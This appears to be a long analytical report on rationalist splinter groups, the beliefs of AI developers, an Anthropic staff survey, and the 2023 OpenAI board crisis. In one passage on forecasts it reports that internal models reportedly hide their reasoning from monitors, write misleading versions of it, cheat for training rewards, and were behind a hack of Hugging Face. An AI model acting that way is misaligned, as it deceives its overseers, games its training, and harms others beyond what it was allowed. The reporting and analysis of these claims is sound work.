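Distrust of ordinary experts adds to the danger. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists often think society reasons badly and that they should work things out for themselves. Some can't do this well. Others realize they can't and, in Taylor's words, "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." They look for someone wiser than the experts and end up deferring to a person whom nobody else checks.

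Distrusting experts has sometimes served rationalists well. Brennan points out that they took COVID-19 seriously while others were saying that masks didn't work, and that they were among the first to warn about AI. Believing whatever most people believe would have kept everyone out of Leverage, but it would also have prevented those successes.

### Enormous stakes and blocked careers

Many rationalists believe that AI as capable as people will arrive soon and could cause human extinction. A consequentialist who accepts this can justify almost anything. A project with a one in a million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive saves 8,000 lives on average, which seems to outweigh almost any harm to a few members of a group house. Nobody can check whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, so the estimate mostly reflects how much someone already believes in the project.

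These stakes also made members feel important. Brennan writes that both the Zizians and the researchers at Leverage felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Someone who knew the Zizians said that this belief made small things seem as huge as big ones, so a gunfight with the police could feel much like an argument about the dishes.

Most people who want to prevent extinction can't get a job doing so. Brennan describes some who are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to the next, while less fortunate ones join any group that says it can help. Engineers in the Middle East also had their careers blocked, but they could blame their governments. A rationalist with depression or attention problems is more likely to blame their own mind, and may then agree to almost any treatment offered as a fix.

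According to Brennan, *The Sequences* especially appeal to such people by seeming to promise an art of thinking that will solve all their problems. Most members of the harmful groups were in a precarious position. Some were mentally ill, some had survived abuse, and some could barely pay for a place to sleep. Transgender people were particularly likely to join, often because their families had rejected them and the group had not.

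But vulnerability and high stakes aren't enough to make a group harmful. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. His beliefs were as grand as anyone's at Leverage. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. These beliefs made his life better. He learned to program, found a job, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

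### Isolation, long conversations and work with an outside test

Brennan thinks harmful groups differed from those that turned out well largely in how people spent their days. Members of harmful groups remembered constantly talking about psychology and each other. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that a person would selfishly let their comrades down. People from groups that turned out well remembered learning to drive, writing blog posts, playing games and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

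Long conversations of this kind can make any small conflict seem vital and unsolvable. They produce guilt in members who fall short and suspicion of outsiders. They are also a bad way to test a theory, because the people discussing it supply all the evidence. A program that doesn't work will fail whatever its programmers believe, but people can fit a theory about someone's hidden motives to almost any answer that person gives.

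The same contrast appeared inside Leverage, where teams with practical goals, such as the one that started the cryptocurrency Reserve, were generally healthier than those whose members spent their days debugging one another's psychology. CFAR worked on psychology too, but it tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that did not seem to leave people happier and better off. That is a weak test, since people often enjoy a workshop that teaches them nothing. Still, the volunteers could go home afterward and had no reason to flatter the organization.

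Isolation removes such checks. A person who hears only from four people who share a belief may feel that everyone agrees. Other rationalists sometimes made the isolation worse. Leverage's researchers had to defend their employer whenever they talked about work at parties, so they went to fewer of them.

But practical work was not enough to protect everyone. Black Lotus had to build a camp in a desert, which was a very clear outside test. The member who ran the construction team benefited greatly from the work, but it did nothing to restrain Dill. The Zizians tried and failed to keep a tugboat afloat, and the failure did not obviously make them doubt their other beliefs. An outside test checks only the beliefs that the task depends on, so a group can be good at construction and still be disastrously wrong about its leader.

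Causation may also run the other way, with people's mental state affecting which team they joined. People who are coping well are more likely to choose practical projects, while those in distress may be drawn to groups that promise to repair their minds. Leverage made this sorting more likely because it disliked firing people and moved those who fit poorly from team to team. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how each team's members were doing when they joined, but the interviews took place years later.

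### Whether rationalists have more such groups

Brennan's title assumes there are many rationalist cults, but nobody has compared the community with others of similar size and age. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces and violent households are common, but reporters seldom write long articles about them unless they have unusual details, such as talk of demons or decision theory.

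Whether the number of murders linked to the rationalist community is unusually high depends on the community's size. Prosecutors accuse Zizians of four murders between 2022 and 2025, not counting the charge over the death of Borhanian, whom Lind shot. The United States has recently had about six murders a year for every 100,000 people. As a rough estimate, at that rate 20,000 rationalists would commit about five murders in four years, and 5,000 would commit about one.

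Neither figure is a fair test. Well-educated people commit far fewer murders than average, so the rationalists would look worse compared with other graduates. But the four deaths all involve one small group, so they are closer to one event than to four. If LaSota had moved to another city in 2016, the community's record might contain no murders.

Counting high-demand groups is just as difficult. Brennan found half a dozen with the help of friends and former partners, and an equally well-connected member of a meditation or theater community might find as many there. The Bay Area has long had groups that explore the mind intensively, some with no link to rationalism. A fair comparison would require searching several communities equally hard and including the groups that did no harm. Brennan's interviews are good evidence about how these groups went wrong, but without such a comparison they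 can't show that rationalist ideas make such groups more common.

Most of Brennan's advice would be sensible even if rationalists were entirely average. Brennan tells individuals to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to do things that can visibly succeed or fail. Before accepting what everyone in a group believes, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. They should be wary of joining a group if they have nowhere else to go, and should trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters.

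For the wider community, Brennan recommends being honest about how few people will find jobs in AI safety, and not treating those who don't as failures. Brennan also advises friends of someone in a worrying group to stay in touch without making them defend it, and asks rationalists to consider "ethical injunctions", which are rules against doing certain things, such as murder, even when there is a very good argument for them. Such rules are hard to reconcile with taking ideas seriously, because following them means rejecting some conclusions before finding the mistake in the argument. But a person who can't tell a sound ten-step argument from a faulty one has good reason to adopt them, and gives up very little by ruling out murder.

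## What AI developers and safety researchers studied and what they believe

The small groups around the rationalist community are weak evidence about the thousands of people who build advanced AI or work to make it safe. Most of these people studied computer science, mathematics or another technical subject, but some of the most influential did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky never went to college, and Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who did much to spread concern about human extinction, are philosophers.

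Their politics also don't match Gambetta and Hertog's profile of engineers. In surveys of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, roughly three-quarters placed themselves on the left or center-left and only a few percent on the right. Readers of LessWrong, many of whom work with computers, mostly call themselves liberals, social democrats or libertarians. These surveys reach only people who choose to answer, but conservative engineers like those in the 1984 Carnegie survey would be a small minority in either group.

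AI companies seldom publish such figures about their staff. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so this may no longer be true of its staff.

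### Who worries about AI

Many AI researchers think their field could end in disaster. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 of them in which 37.8 to 51.4 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts researchers' average estimate of the risk of extinction within 100 years at 14.4 percent in 2023, though individual answers ranged from almost zero to near certainty. An average like this can be far from what any researcher believes. For example, if nine researchers say 5 percent and a tenth says 99 percent, their average is 14.4 percent.

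Nontechnical people also worry about AI. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls that used the same sentence. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Agreeing in a poll requires no effort or commitment, but these figures make it hard to call the concern a fringe belief.

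The public is also more pessimistic than the experts about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, described a "night and day" gap between the public and optimistic AI experts in an interview with the podcaster Wiblin. So AI insiders stand out more for expecting large effects from AI, good or bad, than for fearing it.

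### What training can't explain

Technical training might help explain why AI insiders differ from the public, but it can't explain much of the disagreement among them. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 950 of them technically trained, and half of the 1,000 believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Even if all 50 non-technical employees reject the belief, 500 of the technical employees hold it and 450 don't, so knowing that someone had technical training would barely help you predict what they believe.

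AI researchers with similar degrees, who read many of the same papers, put the risk of human extinction from AI anywhere from almost zero to almost certain, so something else must account for most of the spread. One possible explanation is exposure to particular arguments. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study, those who worried least were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who read them, or that worried people seek them out.

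The limit applies only to comparisons within the group. Finding out whether training makes the whole group different would require comparing its members with people who studied the same subjects but went into other work.

### The expectations gap

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, is the most detailed comparison between AI developers and the public. It asked US adults and Anthropic staff many of the same questions in August 2026. Some questions were about when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves at work.

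| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 (people with jobs) | 5% | over half |
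| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each respondent's answers into an economic model. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference.

Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that the two surveys differed in ways that affect the comparison. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. Half of them answered about 2027 instead of 2030. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent chose "don't know", and the published percentages leave these people out. If the share was in the same range on the Nobel question, only 31 to 34 percent of all the adults asked said they expected such a discovery by 2030. The staff could skip questions but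 had no "don't know" option.

The 1,334 staff answers came from an unweighted internal poll of all departments. If the company had about 5,000 employees at the time, about 27 percent of them replied. The no-assumption bounds from the study of missing records on extremists also apply here. The share of all staff who believe there will be a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could then be anywhere from 24 percent, if everyone who did not reply rejected the idea, to 98 percent, if they all accepted it.

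That range is wide, but the lower end is very unlikely. The whole staff would be no more convinced than the public only if at most 20 percent of the employees who did not reply expected such a discovery, which is about half the rate among US adults. The gap is therefore almost certainly real.

### Better information

The simplest explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's staff know more about AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who has watched this happen has a better reason to expect rapid change than someone who uses a chatbot to edit emails.

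Events since the survey also support the staff's view. By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but this is surely a discovery of that rank, and it came about three months after the survey. The public was also moving toward the staff's view. When the pollsters repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent.

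But access to unreleased models can't fully explain the staff's answers. If staff had based their answers on those models, they would probably have rated AI's present abilities much higher than the public did, and they did not. They may have considered only public models when rating present abilities. Or they may have been influenced by seeing how fast the models had improved.

Information from one workplace can also be misleading. Anthropic has reorganized its work around AI, and much of that work is programming, where a computer can quickly check whether the result runs. Employees who expect the same savings in nursing or construction may be generalizing from an unusual case. This is a bigger problem for the 17.1 percent growth figure than for the question about discoveries, which was only about what AI would be able to do.

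### Selection, money and conformity

Selection could produce the same gap even if staff had no inside information, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to apply to a company that says it will. The odds that a staff member expected a Nobel-level discovery were about 10 to 1, compared with 0.64 to 1 for US adults, or about 16 times the odds. For selection to explain the whole gap, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as other adults to work at Anthropic.

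US adults are the wrong comparison, because the company hires mostly from people who already know a good deal about AI. If 70 percent of those people expected such a discovery, believers would need to be only about four times as likely to join as nonbelievers. That seems quite possible, given how many of the early employees came from the AI safety community.

Financial interest is another possible explanation. Anthropic's shares are worth more if investors think AI will soon do most work, so employees who own shares have a reason to think so too. Wanting something to be true can affect what people honestly believe. When the company went public in November, it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, before falling closer to $1 trillion.

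Financial self-interest is a weaker explanation for beliefs that would hurt the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some insiders think the two companies should stop training new models entirely. A company that did so would soon lose its customers, so this is an odd thing for insiders who own shares to want. Some talk of dangerously powerful products may still be advertising.

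The last explanation is conformity. Employees may adopt their colleagues' expectations, or give the answer they think the people running an internal poll want. An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name, which made it poorly suited to finding out whether employees privately disagreed with the company.

If salaries and colleagues sustain the belief, it should fade in people who leave, so former employees provide some evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September over safety, was still alarmed about how powerful AI was becoming when he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters two months later. But people who leave quietly and lose interest in the subject don't make the news, and former employees may still own shares.

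One finding counts against the idea that staff follow a special ideology. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have had different experiences of AI but share the same theory of the labor market. An ideology, as defined earlier, includes beliefs about how society works, and on this point the staff seem to reason as other Americans do. However, this is only one such belief, and the company was studying its own employees.

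### Data that could separate the explanations

A company could ask job applicants for their forecasts before interviewing them, and again each year. If selection explains the staff view, applicants should already hold it, whereas if conformity does, new employees should move toward it after they arrive, and fastest in teams where everyone agrees. Including applicants who were rejected or turned down an offer would show what people with the same interests believe when they work somewhere else. The *Claude at Work Survey* asked when each person had joined, which would allow a rougher comparison by length of service, but people hired in 2022 may already have differed from people hired in 2026 when they joined.

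The study of expectations also includes 23,075 people from 146 countries who answered a shorter version of the questions on Anthropic's website in September. This group could help because most of them presumably follow AI closely but don't have jobs that give them a reason to believe in it.

Scored forecasts would test whether the staff know more. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One success proves little, since anyone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in a period of rapid progress. The forecasts should therefore cover many separate questions, including some about things that might not happen, such as effects on employment.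 A good score would support the explanation that staff are better informed, but it wouldn't rule out selection, because companies may hire good forecasters.

### The charge of a shared ideology

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the beliefs behind advanced AI are much older than the technology. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

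Gebru and Torres first argue that nobody can test artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for safety, because it is supposed to do nearly everything and is too loosely defined. Engineers can test a translation program, for example, by checking its translations. Gebru and Torres then ask why companies want to build AGI at all. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, gives their answer, which is that the values behind the goal grew out of the eugenics movement.

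*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, people tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In the second, they hope to do it with genetic and other technologies. The two waves are connected through people such as Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with specific, well-defined purposes.

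Torres adds that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have almost the same vision of the future as the effective altruists who fear AI. If so, the two groups are arguing without examining the assumptions they share. Torres also calls the bundle a "new, secular religion" with a heaven that people build for themselves. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since the prospect of paradise or extinction can seem to justify almost anything, as it did in Aum Shinrikyo.

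Brennan gives the most thorough reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepting that people who disagree fiercely about AI share important premises. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will kill people AI could have saved. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares this to American politics, in which Republicans and Democrats agree on elections and free speech without noticing.

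Brennan argues that people can share premises without sharing a single ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive today and future generations, instead of putting everything into whichever cause looks most important. Rationalists also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusion becomes monstrous. Brennan admits that they can't say exactly where to stop following an argument, or why to stop at that point.

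On the comparison to religion, Brennan points out that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world. I don't think resemblance alone makes the comparison more convincing, since climate scientists also warn of disaster and ask for sacrifices.

Many AI developers share connected beliefs that guide what they do, so under the neutral definition used here, it is easy to accept the first part of the charge, that they have an ideology. It is much less clear whether those beliefs form a totalizing worldview. Most people who hold them also give to ordinary charities, obey the law and argue with each other, and the splinter groups are rare exceptions.

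The charge also has little bearing on technical training, since philosophers developed much of longtermism. Brennan suspects that what Torres really dislikes is analytic moral philosophy, with its repugnant thought experiments.

According to Brennan, the real dispute is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Torres, too, has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, and supports a moratorium on AI research. On that policy, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than either is to Andreessen.

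### Forecasts on every side

If the dispute is about facts, forecasts matter more than the history of the ideas. Some of the safety community's warnings have held up well. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was still weak and people were watching it. Mills's sources now say that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hide their reasoning from human monitors or write a misleading version of it. They also say that models have become better at cheating to earn rewards in training.

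The community has also made some badly wrong predictions. In the late 1990s, for example, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010. Nobody has compiled a complete list of the community's predictions, and almost any group would look wise if judged only by its famous successes.

Accelerationists were right that AI would advance quickly. But their view can override other duties as easily as fear of extinction can, because almost any safety rule looks like murder to someone who believes every delay kills people. Many accelerationists also invest in AI, so the financial explanation applies to them at least as strongly as to Anthropic's staff. Those who thought the dangers were imaginary have to account for the unreleased models that, according to Mills, were responsible for a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

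People who dismissed AI progress have the worst record on capabilities. Anyone who said that language models could only rearrange what people had already written was wrong, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Selection and conformity can affect skeptics too, since a critic whose readers expect scorn for the industry risks alienating them by admitting that its products work. But skeptics can still be right about other things. Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test a general system, for example, looks stronger now that companies are struggling to test theirs.

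### Deference

Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. If 100 people take their estimate of the danger from the same essay, their estimates should count as one opinion.

Effective altruists have criticized themselves for deferring too much. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued on their main forum that people gave Yudkowsky's views on AI risk too much weight, partly citing Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast. Some deference is unavoidable, because few people have time to study AI, pandemics and malaria nets in depth. It does the most harm when people repeat someone else's estimate as if they had reached it independently, because others then count the same estimate twice.

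Safety researchers first publish much of their work as forum posts, preprints or company reports, often without outside review. Errors can spread quickly, and readers may upvote conclusions they already like. But anyone can reply within hours, and readers consider criticism of powerful allies.

A recent example is *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026). CA23 thinks that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and that it plans to then pause and use its lead over competitors to do safety research. CA23 gives six arguments for this strategy before arguing against it, and predicts that the lead will be less than a month.

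The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less hostile. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks its approach makes sense if the problems are hard but solvable with care and competence, and looks grim if they are harder than that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. This criticism suggests that people in the movement can criticize its leaders.

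### The dispute over releasing the strongest models

The sharpest disagreement is inside the companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. Some think researchers will solve the problem. Others want to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

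OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Its head of alignment research had already written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, so at least one senior employee could say this under his own name, although Mills's sources were anonymous.

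The dispute is good evidence that employees don't all defer to their executives. It is weaker evidence of epistemic health, a group's ability to notice and correct its own errors, including those most members share. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the models are extraordinarily powerful, so the dispute can't reveal a mistake about that. Outsiders can check part of this claim, for example by reading a proof, but they can't examine a model that the company keeps private.

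Two dozen sources also can't show how common each view is. Some are people outside the companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. An outside organization could poll all staff anonymously, asking whether they would release the strongest model, keep it internal or stop training, and whether they had felt free to tell their managers what they thought.

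## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Most of the employees who oppose releasing today's strongest models spoke to reporters anonymously, so outsiders can't judge their motives. There is much better evidence about an earlier conflict at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Many commentators at the time saw a clash of ideologies, in which effective altruists who feared AI tried to stop a businessman from rushing to sell it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, later sued the company, and most of the main participants in the crisis testified under oath in that case.

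### How a nonprofit could dismiss him

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Its founders soon decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise enough money, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They created one in 2019. The new company capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

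A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but this part of his testimony describes ordinary nonprofit practice.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Three more directors had left earlier that year. Altman's critics had four votes, enough for a majority on a board of six but one short on a board of nine. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he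 had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until the departures changed the board's majority.

### Five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16 and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever told Altman by video call the next day. The board's public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president in protest (Fortune, 2023).

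Murati soon began trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and every employee who wanted to follow him. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to accept his offer. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

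On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Effective altruism and safety

Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and McCauley had sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. During the crisis, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner was the most supportive of it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

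Sutskever also confirmed that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. The mission was to benefit humanity, and a nonprofit's directors are supposed to care about the mission more than the company, so her reply is weaker evidence of a totalizing worldview than it might seem. Sutskever thought she was wrong that weekend but said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. An effective altruist may find it easier to accept that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but the founders had built that possibility into its structure.

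Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman alone, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was prominent in effective altruism. After Toner's paper appeared, Sutskever had at one point supported removing her from the board. Effective altruism might therefore explain Toner's and McCauley's votes, but not the majority needed to remove Altman.

Technical education doesn't distinguish the two sides either. Toner studied chemical engineering, Murati mechanical engineering, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and Altman computer science, though Altman left Stanford without a degree.

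The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them or the state of its finances.

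The testimony links safety and trust more closely than that. Murati said under oath that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A director who heard this could have trusted the model completely and still been alarmed, because the board of directors could supervise safety only if executives told it the truth. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to become much higher.

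The directors' beliefs about AI therefore probably affected how serious they thought the problem was. Someone who expects a company to build the most powerful technology in history has more reason to worry about an evasive chief executive than someone who expects it to build a useful chatbot. Yet Schizer's testimony suggests that a nonprofit board without such beliefs could have objected to the same conduct.

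### Altman's candor

The directors' own accounts agree that the main complaint was about Altman's honesty. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement gave its reasons accurately.

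Executives made similar complaints. In a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

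These accounts are less independent than they look. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had passed on her claims about several colleagues without asking those colleagues about them, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the dispute over safety review, had gone through that review. So when Sutskever and Murati made the same accusation, the directors often had only one source. The launch of ChatGPT is better evidence, because the directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about it.

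Altman denied the charge at the trial and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns.

WilmerHale's review has its own limits. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm, as OpenAI (2023) announced. OpenAI released a summary but not the report, according to OODA Loop (2024), so outsiders can't see which accusations the lawyers checked. Much of the testimony against Altman reached the public through Musk's lawyers, who chose which parts of the recorded depositions to play. Even so, WilmerHale and the witnesses against Altman both describe a board that no longer trusted him,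 and they disagree mainly about whether that was reason enough to dismiss him.

### Rivalry

Some accusations in Sutskever's memo were about his own position. He wrote that Altman had undermined him and played him off against another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, by telling the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati's complaints were also about her job. In a document from September 2022, she asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly and said that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn". She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

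Resentment probably made Sutskever and Murati more willing to believe the worst of Altman, but it doesn't explain the dismissal well. Sutskever did not ask for Altman's job, and Murati gave up the chance to keep it when she tried to bring him back. The three outside directors had no careers at OpenAI to advance. Toner did have a personal reason to oppose Altman, who had wanted her off the board after her paper appeared. But trying to remove a director for criticizing the company is also a way of resisting oversight, so her vote could be explained by resentment or by concern about oversight.

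According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever testified in May 2026 that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. His complaint about Altman's management and his fear about AI were closely connected.

### Why almost everyone signed

The employees' financial stake may help explain why Altman returned, though it can't explain why the board dismissed him. Journalists reported at the time that OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million in January could therefore hope to sell them for about $3 million, but would lose the sale if the company collapsed. Microsoft had also promised to match the pay of any employee who joined it, so employees could threaten to resign without putting much of their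 pay at risk.

Loyalty and judgment are also plausible explanations. Many employees admired Altman, who had raised the money for their work. They may also have judged that the board was wrong to dismiss a successful chief executive while giving them almost no reason. They wrote in their letter that the board's process had "undermined our mission and company".

The strongest evidence that the letter was not a vote of confidence in Altman comes from its best-known signatories. Sutskever had recommended dismissing him and written the case for it. He told the court he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence for that case, and in June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to bring him back. Both could think badly of Altman's conduct and still want him back if the alternative was the company's collapse.

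Other employees faced the same choice, and every new signature made the company's collapse more likely if the board refused. Suppose a third of the staff wanted Altman back on his merits, another third would sign once a third of their colleagues had, and the rest would sign once two-thirds had. Everyone would end up signing, although only about 257 of the 770 held the view the letter seemed to express. Nobody knows the true proportions. An anonymous ballot on the first evening would have helped to estimate them, as would comparing employees who had many shares with new ones who had few.

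### Who knew what

The staff decided without knowing the most important facts. They had not seen Sutskever's memo, and most did not know that Murati had helped build the case against Altman. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor. When employees saw her name at the top of the letter, they could reasonably conclude that the executive who knew Altman's work best thought the accusations were unfounded. But Murati said at the trial that she stood by her criticisms.

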